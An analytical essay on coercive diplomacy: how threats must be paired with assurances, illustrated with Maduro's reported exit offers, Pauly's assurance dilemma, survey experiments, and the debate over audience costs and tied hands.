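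These figures don't show whether a coercer should have refused the exit, because the alternative was often a longer fight. *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?* (Escriba-Folch and Krcmaric, 2017) credits last-minute diplomacy with averting bloodshed in the Gambia by persuading President Yahya Jammeh to retire abroad. A coercer has to weigh the violence an exit avoids now against some chance of trouble later. That balance could be different in disputes between states, because a state that withdraws from a neighbour's territory usually takes its army home, while an ousted ruler leaves his behind.

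### What Maduro was offered

Nicolás Maduro reportedly had more than one chance to leave Venezuela, at least one of them with a deadline. He spoke with Trump on 21 November 2025, according to Reuters' *Trump rejected Maduro requests on call, options narrow for Venezuela leader* (2025). StratNews Global reported that the offer of safe passage that followed expired a week later, on a Friday. Maduro stayed, and the next Wednesday he said on television that the call had been "respectful and cordial". The Financial Express' *Maduro says call with Trump was respectful and cordial* reports that he presented it as a possible opening for diplomacy.

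Another offer came through the Vatican. On Christmas Eve its secretary of state, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, told the American ambassador to the Holy See that Russia was ready to give Maduro asylum, according to government documents obtained by The Washington Post and cited by Latin Times. Parolin agreed that Maduro had to go but asked the United States to hold back while intermediaries tried to persuade him to leave. A source quoted in Fakti's *Vatican Cardinal Parolin Urges US to Allow Maduro to Flee to Russia* (2026) said that Maduro could have kept his money and that Vladimir Putin would have guaranteed his safety. The Vatican later confirmed the conversation, but Parolin would not discuss the asylum report, according to National Catholic Register's *Vatican Confirms It Tried to Mediate With Maduro to Avoid Military Intervention*. The reported offer of exile in Turkey is more doubtful. Turkish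 president Recep Tayyip Erdoğan denied any such negotiations, according to Medina's *Erdogan desmiente versión sobre exilio de Maduro en Turquía* (2026).

After his capture, Maduro told a Manhattan court that he was innocent and "still president" (ABC News, *Maduro declares 'I am innocent' and 'still president' in Manhattan court appearance*, 2026). In October 2026, Venezuela confirmed that it had not sought his release or claimed immunity for him (Primera, *Venezuela confirms it did not seek Nicolás Maduro's release or request immunity*, 2026).

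Maduro's cheerful account of the phone call is consistent with his taking the offer as a sign of weakness, though a leader in trouble might say the same thing to steady his supporters. Morales (2026), in *Nicolás Maduro Allegedly Dismissed Warning of U.S. Operation to Capture Him*, cites an intelligence report, seen by the news site Infobae, according to which Maduro's defence minister warned him of the operation on 28 December and he ignored the warning. The sourcing is thin, but it agrees with the other reports that he did not believe the threat. None of this shows that the offers caused his disbelief, since he may have doubted the threat from the start.

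The people around Maduro may also have kept him from leaving. Parolin thought that Maduro had been willing to go after the disputed election of July 2024 but that hardliners who feared reprisals had talked him out of it, according to InfoVaticana's *Parolin sought a negotiated way out for Maduro before the US intervention* (2026). Asylum for Maduro would not have protected them, which could explain why he asked Trump to lift sanctions on more than 100 officials.

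### Deadlines, timing and saving face

A deadline stops the target from keeping an offer in reserve while it waits to see whether the coercer weakens. It also makes the offer look less like a plea, because a coercer willing to withdraw it must be willing to go without an agreement. Parolin reportedly advised the United States to set a clear date for Maduro's departure. Trump had set one a month earlier, but the strike that captured Maduro came 36 days after it passed, and the Russian offer appeared in between. Maduro could reasonably have concluded that the dates were flexible. A deadline that passes without visible consequences lowers p, so a coercer should set one only if it is ready to act on that day.

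Deadlines do little to deter low-risk aggression, since a state that expects a grace period can plan to withdraw just before it ends. They also don't stop an enemy from returning. A short deadline may make assurance harder, because a week is not long enough to negotiate an amnesty, let alone close a case at an international court.

A coercer can answer the charge of weakness more directly by making the offer after a show of resolve. Yoder points out that deploying forces is more expensive for a bluffer than for a resolute coercer, because the bluffer pays for troops it will never use. A deployment therefore gives the target evidence about the coercer besides the offer. Suppose it raises p from 0.6 to 0.8 but also makes the target more suspicious, so that q rises from 0.2 to 0.35. If the cost of conceding is 50, the target still defies, because (0.8 − 0.35) × 100 is only 45. If an off-ramp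 then cuts that cost to 35, the target concedes as long as p stays above 0.7. The offer can therefore lower p by 0.1 before the target defies, twice as much as in the original example.

Showing resolve before offering a way out also punishes aggression if the show of resolve hurts the target. Xerxes got his way home from Greece only after the Greeks had beaten his fleet, so nobody watching would have thought he could invade Greece without suffering for it. But the enemy can still come back, and showing resolve first does not guarantee success. Trump's call with Maduro came after months of American pressure, yet Maduro refused to leave on the terms available.

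A coercer can also make compliance less humiliating without changing the demand. The target then has little reason to think the coercer cares less about the issue. It may learn that the coercer would rather not fight, but that is true of nearly every coercer. An aggressor that accepts such an offer still has to give up what it took, so it cannot profit from the attempt. But the offer removes part of the deterrent. In the example of the territory worth 60, removing 15 points of humiliation made the seizure worth trying. Face-saving is therefore safest where potential aggressors fear the material loss more than the embarrassment, or where they cannot count on being offered the same way to save face.

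Letting the target save face does not prevent its return, because an army that withdraws with dignity still has its weapons. To prevent a return, the coercer has to change the terms of the exit, for example by requiring the target to disarm first or by finding a host that will keep an exiled ruler out of politics. Such conditions make complying harder to accept, so the exit provides less relief than intended.

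## How could a closed exit weaken a threat?

Schelling used the example of a gunman to show why a threat needs an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" can deter only because it also means "And if you stop I won't". If the gunman means to shoot either way, the other man may as well take the step, or rush him. Pauly finds the same logic in *King Lear*, where the fool says whatever he likes because he gets whipped for telling the truth, for lying and sometimes for keeping quiet.

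A severe and believable threat can achieve little without an assurance that complying will end the harm, as one ransomware attack shows. In May 2017, hackers linked to North Korea used a virus called WannaCry to encrypt the files on about 230,000 computers in 150 countries, and they demanded $300 to $600 for each machine. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the last chapter of his book, Pauly reports that only about 300 victims had paid a week later, or little more than one in a thousand. Nobody could doubt the threat, because the hackers had already locked the files, but victims had no reason to think that paying would unlock them. The hackers in fact made little effort to restore anything. Some victims presumably had backups or did not need the files, so distrust does not explain every refusal to pay.

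Theorists of coercion have mostly taken assurance for granted. Punishment also hurts the coercer, so a coercer that has got what it wanted should have no reason to go ahead. Cebul and colleagues add that the Cold War made this assumption seem safer than it was. When two states can destroy each other, each can easily believe that the other won't attack unprovoked. A weak state facing the United States today doesn't have that reassurance.

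### Pauly's assurance dilemma

In Pauly's dilemma, strengthening a threat weakens the assurance that the target won't be punished if it complies. Greater military power is the simplest case. A stronger coercer can punish defiance more easily, but it can also punish a target that has complied, and the target can do less about it. Pauly gives several reasons why a coercer might punish a target that has complied.

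The coercer may be lying about what it wants. An army gathering at a border looks much the same whether its government hopes for a concession or has already decided to invade, and negotiations can hide the preparations. Japan kept its diplomats talking to the United States in 1941 after it had chosen war. Tu Mu likewise advised leaving a surrounded army an outlet and then crushing it. A coercer may also gain by attacking a target that has given in, because the attack weakens a rival and warns others. In 1975, after Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez*, Henry Kissinger wanted to show that "it is we who define the hazards", and he called for air strikes even after the United States had secured the crew's release.

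Even an honest coercer can make a target fear that complying won't end the punishment, by tying several demands to it. If a government imposes sanctions over both a weapons program and human rights abuses, a target that gives up only the weapons may get no relief. Schelling noticed that his children defied him when they saw he was "mad already". Criminal law has a similar problem. If robbery carried the death penalty, a robber would have little to lose by killing the victim.

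New disputes can also prevent an old bargain from being carried out. In August 2023 the United States agreed to release $6 billion of frozen Iranian oil revenue in return for five American detainees. Iran freed them in September, and the money went to Qatar, which was to oversee its use. Hamas, which Iran supports, then attacked Israel before Iran had spent any of the money. The United States pressed Qatar to freeze it again.

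A coercer can also lose control of its own side. Governments recruit allies and legislatures to strengthen a threat, and some of these partners can then punish the target on their own. Pauly calls a coalition member a potential spoiler if it wants more from the target than the coercer does. In 2017, for example, the US Congress passed a law that restricted the president's ability to lift sanctions on Russia. The International Criminal Court posed a similar problem for Maduro.

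Pauly's bloodiest example comes from the Seven Years' War. In 1757 a British garrison of 2,300 surrendered Fort William Henry to the French general Montcalm, on terms that let it withdraw. Many of Montcalm's Native allies had travelled hundreds of miles with plunder as their only pay, and they did not accept that he could give it away. They attacked the retreating columns and caused dozens of casualties. Montcalm seems to have made his promise sincerely, but that did not protect the British from his allies.

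Finally, the concession may change the coercer's mind. A government that hands over a secret weapons plant reveals that it had one and lied about it. The coercer may then ask for more, or conclude that it cannot bargain with such a government at all. A sincere promise from the coercer does not remove the target's fear of this, because the coercer does not yet know what it will learn or how it will react. The target is therefore safest if it admits only what the coercer already knows.

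A target may concede even if some of these fears remain. Pauly distinguishes the fear that sanctions will stay on after a concession from the fear that a later government will bring them back. A target that expects immediate relief may accept some risk that sanctions will return, but promises about the distant future are irrelevant if it expects no relief even now.

### What tying hands does to the sum

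The running example shows how a stronger threat can lead to more defiance. The chance of punishment was 0.6 after defiance (p) and 0.2 after compliance (q), and the damage (D) was 100, so the right side of the inequality was 40.

Suppose the coercer ties its hands by bringing in two allies, which raises p to 0.8. Suppose also that each of the three has an independent 20 percent chance of punishing the target after it complies, and that any one of them could do the full damage. The chance that at least one punishes it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. With q rounded to 0.5, the right side becomes (0.8 − 0.5) × 100 = 30. A target that would lose 35 by conceding would have complied before the allies joined but now defies the threat.

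Adding pressure is an inefficient way to solve this problem. If q stays at 0.5, even a threat certain to be carried out raises the right side only to 50, which is not enough to move a target that would lose 50 by conceding. The coercer could instead threaten more damage, but with p at 0.8 it would need a D of more than 167, compared with 125 before it recruited the allies.

It is less clear how often tying hands has this effect. Pauly describes the trade-off as if it applied to almost anything that strengthens a threat, which seems too broad. A coercer that burns its bridges, in Schelling's sense, commits itself to act if the target defies it, but not to punish the target for complying. A president who promises on television to strike unless an army withdraws by Friday will look weak if the army stays and no strike comes, and may look dishonest if the army leaves and the strike comes anyway.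 Such a promise should make punishment for defiance more likely and leave the chance of punishment after compliance about the same, or slightly lower.

The dilemma is more serious when the coercer gains a general ability or appetite for punishment. Larger forces, an angry public and a sanctions law that the president cannot suspend all make it harder for the target to believe that the coercer will show restraint, whatever the target does. The severity of the dilemma therefore depends on whether the thing that forces the coercer to punish a defiant target also stops it from sparing a compliant one. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly lists how burning bridges affects assurances among the questions that scholars still need to answer.

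### Three remedies, and what they cost

Pauly proposes one remedy for tangled demands, one for spoilers and one for the fear of self-incrimination.

A coercer can fix the problem of tangled demands by giving each demand its own punishment, which it can lift separately. Suppose it makes two demands and backs both with a single punishment of 100. The target would lose 20 by meeting one demand and 45 by meeting the other. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.2, the target refuses both, because it would lose 65 by meeting both, which is more than 0.4 × 100 = 40, and would gain nothing by meeting only one. If the coercer instead attaches a punishment of 60 to the easier demand and 40 to the harder one, the target will meet the easier one, because 20 is less than 0.4 × 60 = 24. The coercer gains a concession without adding to its threat, although the target still refuses the harder demand.

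Separating demands also gives the target some evidence of good faith. The coercer has to decide which demands matter most, and this angers the people who care about the others. Pauly argues that a coercer looking for a pretext to attack would be less likely to accept this political backlash. Governments often leave their demands linked to avoid it.

To manage spoilers, a coercer has to show the target that it can keep the bargain it makes. It can win spoilers over, compensate them or leave them out of the talks until it has a deal. It helps if the target can see this happening, for example by overhearing the coercer argue with an ally. But such allies may have been the reason the target took the threat seriously, so sidelining them lowers q but may also lower p.

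Sharing knowledge means telling the target what the coercer already knows about its misconduct. A suspect is more willing to bargain once investigators have shown that a confession will tell them nothing new. A government that does this can expose secret sources to an enemy. Sharing knowledge also works only if the coercer knows most of the misconduct, because otherwise the target learns what it can still hide.

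American strategy documents give little sign that officials think in these terms. Pauly counted about thirteen threats for each coercive assurance in eighteen National Security Strategies from 1987 to 2021. The count is good evidence of what officials choose to emphasise in public, but weaker evidence of what targets hear, since governments often give assurances in private or leave them unspoken.

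### An experiment on American citizens

Cebul and colleagues tested whether people make the inferences this theory requires. In March 2018 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans and asked them to imagine advising the US government in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The Chinese leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if the United States refuses. Experts in the scenario explain that these measures would be provocations against American forces in the East China Sea.

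The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some respondents read that the United States had military superiority in the region, and others read that China did. All of them read that China and Vietnam had divided a disputed island chain in 2020, but some read that China had kept to the deal and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

Respondents then judged how likely China was to carry out its threat if the United States refused, and how likely it was to contest the American presence even if the United States conceded. These two judgements correspond closely to p and q. The researchers reversed the second one, so that a higher score meant more faith in China's restraint. Respondents also chose among four responses, ranging from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. The effects, before the researchers added control variables, were:

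| What respondents read | Belief in the threat (five-point scale) | Belief in restraint (five-point scale) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is militarily superior | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | No clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Greater power made the threat more credible and the assurance less credible, as the theory of the dilemma implies. The effect on the threat was about twice as large, so on balance respondents became more willing to give way. Cebul and colleagues suspect that power would help the coercer less, or even hurt, where the target already believes the threat. The typical respondent thought China about as likely as not to follow through, so their estimate had plenty of room to rise.

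A record of restraint lowered q without lowering p, so a coercer can become more reassuring without looking weaker. With other characteristics held at their averages, a reputation for restraint made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist.

The effects are real but small. China's record with Vietnam accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in willingness to resist, and the balance of power for less than 1 percent. The comparison also has no neutral group, since everybody read either that China had kept its word or that it had then sought more. The 13 percent therefore combines the benefit of a good record with the harm from a bad one.

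The average respondent thought that giving up the islands would barely reduce the chance of China harassing American forces. If the five possible answers are treated as evenly spaced probabilities from 0 to 1, respondents who read about the broken deal put the chance of harassment at roughly 0.50 after a refusal (p) and 0.57 after a concession (q). They thought harassment was at least as likely after a concession as after a refusal. The record of restraint lowered q to about 0.49, which only made the two about equal. The wording may be part of the reason, since the question about concessions asked what China would do "at a later date", which allows more time for harassment.

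The researchers also estimated how much of each effect passed through beliefs about threats and how much through beliefs about assurances. China's power made the threat more believable, which made respondents readier to concede, but it also made the assurance less believable, which made them less ready. These estimates assume that no hidden trait shapes both the beliefs and the decision. A general dislike of China, for example, could make respondents both distrust its promises and want to resist it.

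Cebul and colleagues argue that surveying citizens instead of leaders is, if anything, a hard test, because experienced policymakers think further ahead than most people and so should pay more attention to what happens after a concession. The results were similar among the respondents who most resembled policymakers. This is a fair argument about the direction of the effects, but not necessarily about their size. A leader in a real crisis may lose office or be killed, and has to judge a coercer's record from conflicting reports instead of one clear paragraph. The target in the survey was also the United States, which could retaliate and was being asked to concede islands that were not its own. A small state that receives an American ultimatum is in a much worse position, and probably has more reason to worry about q.

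### When a target needs more assurance

In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017), Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus use a formal model to conclude that threats are useful in most disputes, but assurances are necessary only when the two sides would fight without them. Threats are useful because there is usually a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and a threat can move the outcome toward the coercer's end of that range. In the model, the sides would fight without assurances either because they place too little value on compromises between total victory and total defeat, or because the balance of power is shifting.

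A concession can itself shift the balance of power. When Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it also lost its border fortifications, and with them much of its ability to resist the next demand. A target in that position has good reason to ask for more than a vague assurance that no further demands will follow, and to doubt any assurance it gets. Kydd and McManus use the same crisis to discuss false assurances.

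This seems to contradict Pauly, who holds that successful coercion always needs some assurance. Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "assurance". Kydd and McManus ask when a state should give an explicit assurance, whereas Pauly also counts the assurance that every conditional threat implies. If a target already puts q at 0.05, it believes the implied assurance, and with D at 100 even a perfect guarantee would add only 5 to the right side of the inequality. If it puts q at 0.5, a perfect guarantee would add 50. An explicit assurance helps coercers most when they have a bad record, several demands or unruly allies.

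Kydd and McManus also disagree with Cebul and colleagues about what would make an assurance believable. In Kydd and McManus's work, a leader who breaks a public assurance is punished politically at home. Cebul and colleagues doubt that this punishment is severe enough to rely on, and the experiments that Yoder cites, in which audiences hardly punished broken assurances, support that doubt. Cebul and colleagues put more weight on a record of restraint, but a record takes years to build, so it is of little help to a government that enters a crisis without one.

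### Why weak states resist strong ones

A target may also refuse because of what giving way would reveal about it. The political scientist Todd Sechser has developed this explanation in several works. In the simplest model in his *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, two states dispute something worth 100. If the target refuses a demand, they fight for all of it, and each suffers its own losses from the fighting, whoever wins. Suppose the coercer would win 60 percent of the time and the target's losses would be worth 20. The target can expect 40 − 20 = 20 from a war, so it will accept any demand up to 80. A coercer that knows all this asks for 80 and gets it. A stronger coercer would ask for more and also get it. In this model, more power therefore increases the demand but does not change the chance of success.

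War becomes possible when the coercer does not know how tough the target is. Suppose that fighting would cost a tough target only 5, so that it would accept no demand above 65. The coercer can ask for 65 and be certain of success, or ask for 80 and risk a war, which would cost the coercer itself 10. The gamble pays if the chance that the target is tough is less than:

(20 − 5) / (10 + 20) = 0.5

Suppose a stronger coercer would win 70 percent of the time and lose 6 by fighting, while a weak target would lose 24 and a tough one 6. The same formula gives (24 − 6) / (6 + 24) = 0.6, so the stronger coercer risks a larger demand in cases where the weaker one would have made a smaller, safer one. If coercers' estimates of the chance that the target is tough are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of threats that fail rises from 12.5 to 18 percent. By the same reasoning, Sechser expects coercion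 to succeed more often against targets that look tough, because coercers ask them for less.

The prospect of a second dispute makes weak targets harder to coerce. Suppose both sides value a possible later dispute half as much as the present one, because it may never happen. A weak target that gives in now reveals its weakness and will face a demand of 80 next time. If it fights now, it can appear tough and face a demand of only 65. The most it will accept in the first dispute therefore falls from 80 to 72.5. If the coercer demands 75, the target will go to war, although it would have accepted that demand had it expected no further disputes.

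Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that strong coercers tend to underestimate how much a target's reputation suffers when it gives way, so they offer too little in smaller demands or side payments to make up for it. His main example is Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted Finnish territory and a naval base to protect Leningrad, and he did not believe the Finns would stand up to him. They refused, and he invaded. Finland eventually lost more land than he had first demanded, but the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

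In *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, Sechser (2018) found support for this reasoning in a dataset of more than 200 coercive threats. Targets gave in more readily when they had less reason to expect future challenges. According to Cebul and colleagues, his statistical work also shows that targets resisted more when the coercer was close by, had attacked them before, or could send forces a long way, even though those characteristics should make a threat more believable. However, the data only record what targets did, so their fears have to be inferred.

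Cebul and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation for the same pattern. Sechser argues that the target fights to look tough and discourage later demands. Cebul and colleagues argue that it expects those demands whatever it does, so it keeps what it has for as long as it can. Finland's refusal fits either account, but the two imply different advice. If the target is worried about its reputation, the coercer can help by keeping the concession quiet or letting the target claim that it gave up little. Neither step would reassure a target that expects another ultimatum anyway, because it needs some evidence that the demands will stop.

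### Whether rewards solve the problem

Sechser's side payments are where Pauly disagrees with him most directly. Pauly objects that bribes do nothing about the source of the target's suspicion.

The inequality suggests that a large enough reward can still work. With p at 0.8, q at 0.5 and D at 100, the right side is 30, so a target that would lose 50 by conceding needs a reward worth more than 20. If it thinks there is only an even chance that the coercer will deliver, the promised reward has to exceed 40. As q approaches p, the expected value of the reward has to rise toward the full 50. When q equals p, the threat contributes nothing and the reward alone has to secure the concession. So payments can offset a target's losses, as Sechser argues, but they leave the threat as weak as before, as Pauly argues.

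Pauly has since given rewards a larger role. *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* (Pauly 2025) notes that scholars generally find that rewards improve the odds of successful diplomacy, even though they may reveal a lack of resolve. Pauly adds that making an offer can persuade a target that the coercer wants a deal, especially if the offer hurts the coercer at home. In his account, an American offer in 2013 to let Iran keep some uranium enrichment sped up secret talks. If an offer does persuade the target, the reward can be smaller. In the example, if q fell from 0.5 to 0.4, a reward worth just over 10 would be enough.

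Pauly also warns against rewards that shift the balance of power, since they create new fears about later bargains, and against promised rewards that arrive late. Some analysts blame the collapse of a 1994 nuclear agreement with North Korea partly on slow progress by the United States toward building the reactors it had promised, although North Korea cheated too.

The coercer might do better to pay the spoilers. In the example with two allies, persuading one to stand down would cut q from about 0.49 to 0.36, and persuading both would bring it back to 0.2. If p stayed at 0.8, the right side would then be 60 and the target would concede without any reward. In practice p would probably fall too, because the allies had raised it, but with q at 0.2 the target would still concede as long as p stayed above 0.7.

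## Do states burn their own exits, and does it help them?

In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon suggested that leaders could make it harder for themselves to back down from a threat by putting their own popularity at risk. A leader who threatens another country in public and then backs down may look weak or incompetent to voters, who can remove him for it. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. Foreign audiences can impose one too, but Fearon thought domestic audiences mattered most.

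### How audience costs are supposed to work

Audience costs can raise p, the chance that punishment follows defiance, in two ways. Snyder and Borghard (2011) explain in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that in Fearon's argument a leader's willingness to take the political risk shows resolve, and that the threat can also give the leader a new reason to fight.

An example with made-up numbers separates the two effects. Suppose a target faces one of three equally likely coercers, each of which would lose 20 by backing down. Going to war would lose a firm coercer 10, a wavering one 30 and a bluffing one 60. Only the firm coercer would fight, so p is one in three. If the threat is public and backing down would lose the leader a further 15 in support, the total loss from backing down rises to 35. The wavering coercer would then fight as well, and p would rise to two in three. The bluffer would still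 back down, but the larger loss gives it a reason not to make the threat. If no bluffers made threats, p would rise to 1. Some would probably gamble on the target giving way, so p would be between two in three and 1.

If the target defies the threat anyway, the wavering coercer loses 30 in a war that it could have avoided by accepting a loss of 20. Two wavering states that both make public threats can end up fighting each other, like the two drivers who both throw out their steering wheels.

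Fearon expected democracies to gain the most from this, because their voters can easily punish a leader. He predicted that democracies would win more crises and make fewer half-hearted threats. Later he compared tying hands with "sinking costs", which means showing resolve by paying for something in advance, such as a mobilisation. He concluded that leaders should generally prefer tying hands, even though it makes war more likely. The argument caught on quickly, and Washington Monthly's *Are Threats More Credible When They Come From Democracies* (2012) called it a mainstay of introductory theory courses for doctoral students.

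### Five ways to tie a state's hands

The political scientist Dan Reiter argues in *Untied Hands* (2025) that governments almost never burn their own exits, and that they prefer to keep the freedom to stay out of a war they don't want. The introduction lists five devices that Schelling and others thought states used to give up that freedom, and reports what Reiter found when he looked for them in the years since 1945.

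| Device | How it would tie a state's hands | What Reiter found |
|---|---|---|
| Brinkmanship | Creates a risk of war that leaders can't fully control | Wars almost never began by accident, and no state deliberately created the risk to gain leverage |
| Alliance treaties and public pledges | Put the state's reputation at stake | Every alliance treaty left its members room to stay out of a war |
| Tripwire forces | The deaths of a few soldiers would make a larger intervention hard to avoid | Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small forces to Europe for this purpose |
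| Mad leaders | A leader who seems irrational might carry out a suicidal threat | Mao, Khrushchev and Nixon tried to appear mad, and it did not work |
| Automatic response | Takes the decision away from people who might hesitate | No state let a computer start a war |

The last device, the doomsday machine, is the purest form of burning a bridge. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, on which Schelling advised, such a machine responds to an attack by destroying humanity, and nobody can switch it off. The Soviet Union later built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Reiter says it did not give a computer the ability to start a nuclear war, though many people have described it as a real doomsday machine.

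Treaties are a less obvious case, because governments sign them in public and often describe them as binding. Reiter found no clear violation of an alliance treaty since 1945. He attributes this to wording that lets a government stay out of an ally's war without breaking its promise, rather than to treaties tying governments' hands. When governments want to commit themselves more firmly, they use spoken statements, and usually go no further than they think they must.

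His main exception is Vietnam. In 1964 President Johnson believed that an alliance treaty, the Manila Pact, obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam. But the treaty was flexible enough that American presidents, including Johnson, used it to stay out of several other conflicts. So a leader can feel bound by a treaty that leaves him a way out, and may then fight a war that a more careful reader would have avoided.

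Tripwire forces may not even deter. According to *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), a substantial American force deterred North Korea from attacking the South in 1949, but a small one failed to do so in 1950. The comparison is suggestive, but North Korea had other reasons to be bolder by 1950, since the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon and the Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949. The explanation still makes sense, because a large force can stop an invader from winning quickly, whereas a tripwire force relies on the threat that reinforcements will come later.

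Reiter thinks some devices for tying hands would work if a government used them, and that governments avoid them for this reason. A device that forces a state to fight will also force it into a war it should stay out of. He does not claim that states never tie their hands. His argument is limited to war, and he accepts that people may tie their hands more willingly when they write constitutions or criminal sentencing rules, where a mistake is less catastrophic.

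### Could rarely used commitments still work?

Defenders of tied hands have a good reply to Reiter. If a commitment is frightening enough, the target gives in before anything happens, so historians find no accidental war and no leader punished for backing down. The strongest audience costs would then be the hardest to observe.

Reiter tests this reply for brinkmanship by looking for the successes it implies, cases in which a target gave in because it feared an accidental war. He searched two datasets covering every attempt at coercion that involved a nuclear-armed state and found none, though he counts the Cuban missile crisis as a partial exception.

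That is a strong answer for compellence, because demands and concessions leave a record. It is weaker for deterrence, because a government that considered attacking West Berlin and dropped the idea would not appear in a dataset of coercion attempts. Here Reiter has to rely more on documents that show what leaders intended, but a device can work without anyone having intended it. Kennedy may have kept troops in Berlin for other reasons while Soviet planners still believed that killing them would start a war.

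The lack of accidental wars is also only weak evidence against a small risk of one in each crisis. Snyder and Borghard count 54 crises since 1945 that involved the United States. If each had carried an independent 1 percent risk of accidental war, the chance of avoiding one in all 54 would be 0.99⁵⁴, or about 58 percent. With a 5 percent risk in each, it would be about 6 percent. Large risks are therefore unlikely, but a 1 percent chance of nuclear war might still frighten a target. Reiter has better evidence in the book's chapter on *Brinkmanship*, where he argues that leaders in the Berlin and Taiwan Straits crises worked to keep the risk of accidents down, which is the opposite of what a brinkman should do.

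He sees the same caution in recent conflicts. In July 2025 he pointed out that Iran had answered American strikes by attacking a base it knew had missile defences, and had left more vulnerable American warships alone. This let Iran show that it was willing to retaliate while keeping its chance to stop.

### Looking for leaders who paid

Snyder and Borghard tested Fearon's theory by searching crises since 1945 for a case in which the public had opposed military action but then punished its leader for threatening it and not following through. They found no clear case. They then studied the crises that seemed most likely to support the theory.

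The clearest ultimatum came in the Suez crisis, where Britain and France began as coercers and became targets when the United States forced them to stop. On 30 October 1956 they gave Egypt twelve hours to pull its troops back from the canal and demanded that it let their own forces in. President Nasser refused. Britain and France bombed Egyptian airfields, landed a small force and began to withdraw on 6 November.

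A few days after the ceasefire, 53 percent of British voters agreed with the way the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the crisis, though voters who cared about empty threats should have been angry with him. In September, only 34 percent had wanted to threaten Egypt with troops, while 49 percent were against it. Eden resigned in January because of his health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. The French prime minister, Guy Mollet, stayed in office and became more popular.

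Britain and France had carried out part of their threat, so voters may not have seen it as a bluff. Snyder and Borghard reply that half-measures ought to make the embarrassment worse, and that nobody in Britain claimed the operation had succeeded. American financial pressure had also given voters an obvious reason to accept the withdrawal. This makes Suez a weaker test, but it also shows how easily a leader can find an excuse.

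Democracy may even have made this threat less believable. One of Nasser's advisers recalled that he had planned to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war, but dropped the plan after seeing films of a huge antiwar rally in London.

Jimmy Carter did suffer politically during the Iran hostage crisis. Iranian students seized American diplomats in Tehran in November 1979, and on 17 April 1980 Carter warned that military action would be the only step left if sanctions failed. A week later he sent a rescue mission, which he had to call off. He lost the election that November. But by mid-March, before he made the threat, 60 percent of Americans already wanted stronger action. The public seems to have punished him for being too soft, and would probably have done so even if he had made no threat. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaint that his actions did not match his threats, although pollsters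 never asked about this.

Carter had more success with earlier warnings of grave consequences if Iran harmed the hostages or put them on trial. He made some of these in private, where voters could not hold him to them, and backed them with the largest fleet in the Indian Ocean since the Second World War. The demand was also much easier to meet, since Iran only had to refrain from acting.

In India's border dispute with China, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru looks more like a leader trapped by his own words, but he may have trapped himself in a policy he already wanted. In 1959 he published his uncompromising letters to China, and the public was outraged. He reportedly told a colleague that he would lose office if he gave up territory. But he had taken a hard line from the start, and he ordered the crucial troop deployments at the end of 1960, when public interest had died down. India and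 China went to war in 1962.

Leaders also tend to leave themselves loopholes. Snyder and Borghard cite an older study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found no threat that created a commitment where none had existed. Leaders preferred vague phrases such as "grave consequences". When they did issue a clear ultimatum, they had nearly always already decided to fight.

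Snyder and Borghard's test is demanding because the people who want a tough policy are often the same people who dislike broken threats, so the two motives are hard to separate. But the test fits the claim, because if voters want war whatever the leader says, their opinions already constrain him and he gains little by making a speech. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, reviewing Reiter's book, calls the shortage of clear examples a red flag for the theory.

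### Do democracies make better threats?

For years the best support for Fearon's theory came from large datasets of international disputes, in which democracies seemed to get their way more often. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) found that these datasets contained few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind. Many entries recorded other kinds of clashes. The datasets also measured dispute outcomes in ways that did not show whether a threat had worked.

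This removes most of the evidence that democracies have an advantage, but it does not prove that they have none. Even a real advantage would not have to come from audience costs. Snyder and Borghard mention other explanations, such as democracies choosing their targets more carefully, or an opposition party supporting the threat, which shows the target that the country is united.

### Moving troops

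Governments often move ships or soldiers when they make a threat. Fearon argues that this ties a leader's hands because calling the forces home is humiliating. Post and Sechser, in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, used new data on coercive threats to test that explanation against a simpler one, that the forces help because they can fight.

One study found that mobilising during a crisis makes compellent threats more effective, probably by changing the local balance of power rather than through its political effects. The Korean case is consistent with this, since abandoning either American force would have embarrassed a president, but only the larger force could have held off an invasion.

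The two explanations overlap more than this suggests. *Military coercion in interstate crises*, a formal model, treats mobilisation as a way of tying hands because it improves the chance of winning a war. In the earlier illustration, the wavering coercer would lose 30 by fighting and 20 by backing down. If moving troops into position cuts its expected loss from fighting to 15, it will fight a target that defies it. Backing down still loses it 20, so it has become more committed without making retreat any worse and has no need to burn its own exit.

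The drawback is Pauly's assurance dilemma, since troops that raise p may also raise q, the chance of punishment after compliance.

### Untying the other side's hands

Audience costs depend on what voters think, and the target can try to change that. If a president has promised to defend a small country, for example, the invader can give him a good excuse to break the promise. In *Untying Hands*, Quek (2021) tested three ways of doing this: a counterthreat, a reassurance, and an appeal to the norm that outsiders should not interfere.

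In one experiment, about 1,500 Americans read that a country had invaded its neighbour. The US president said that American forces would push the invaders out if the attack continued. It continued, but the president sent no troops, and the invader won. One group read only this. The other five groups each read one more sentence before learning how the crisis ended. In three of them, the invader threatened to make intervention very costly, promised to cooperate with the United States on regional stability after the war, or said that the conflict was purely between it and its neighbour. In the other two, the head of the United Nations called unilateral intervention inappropriate, or military experts warned that it would be very costly.

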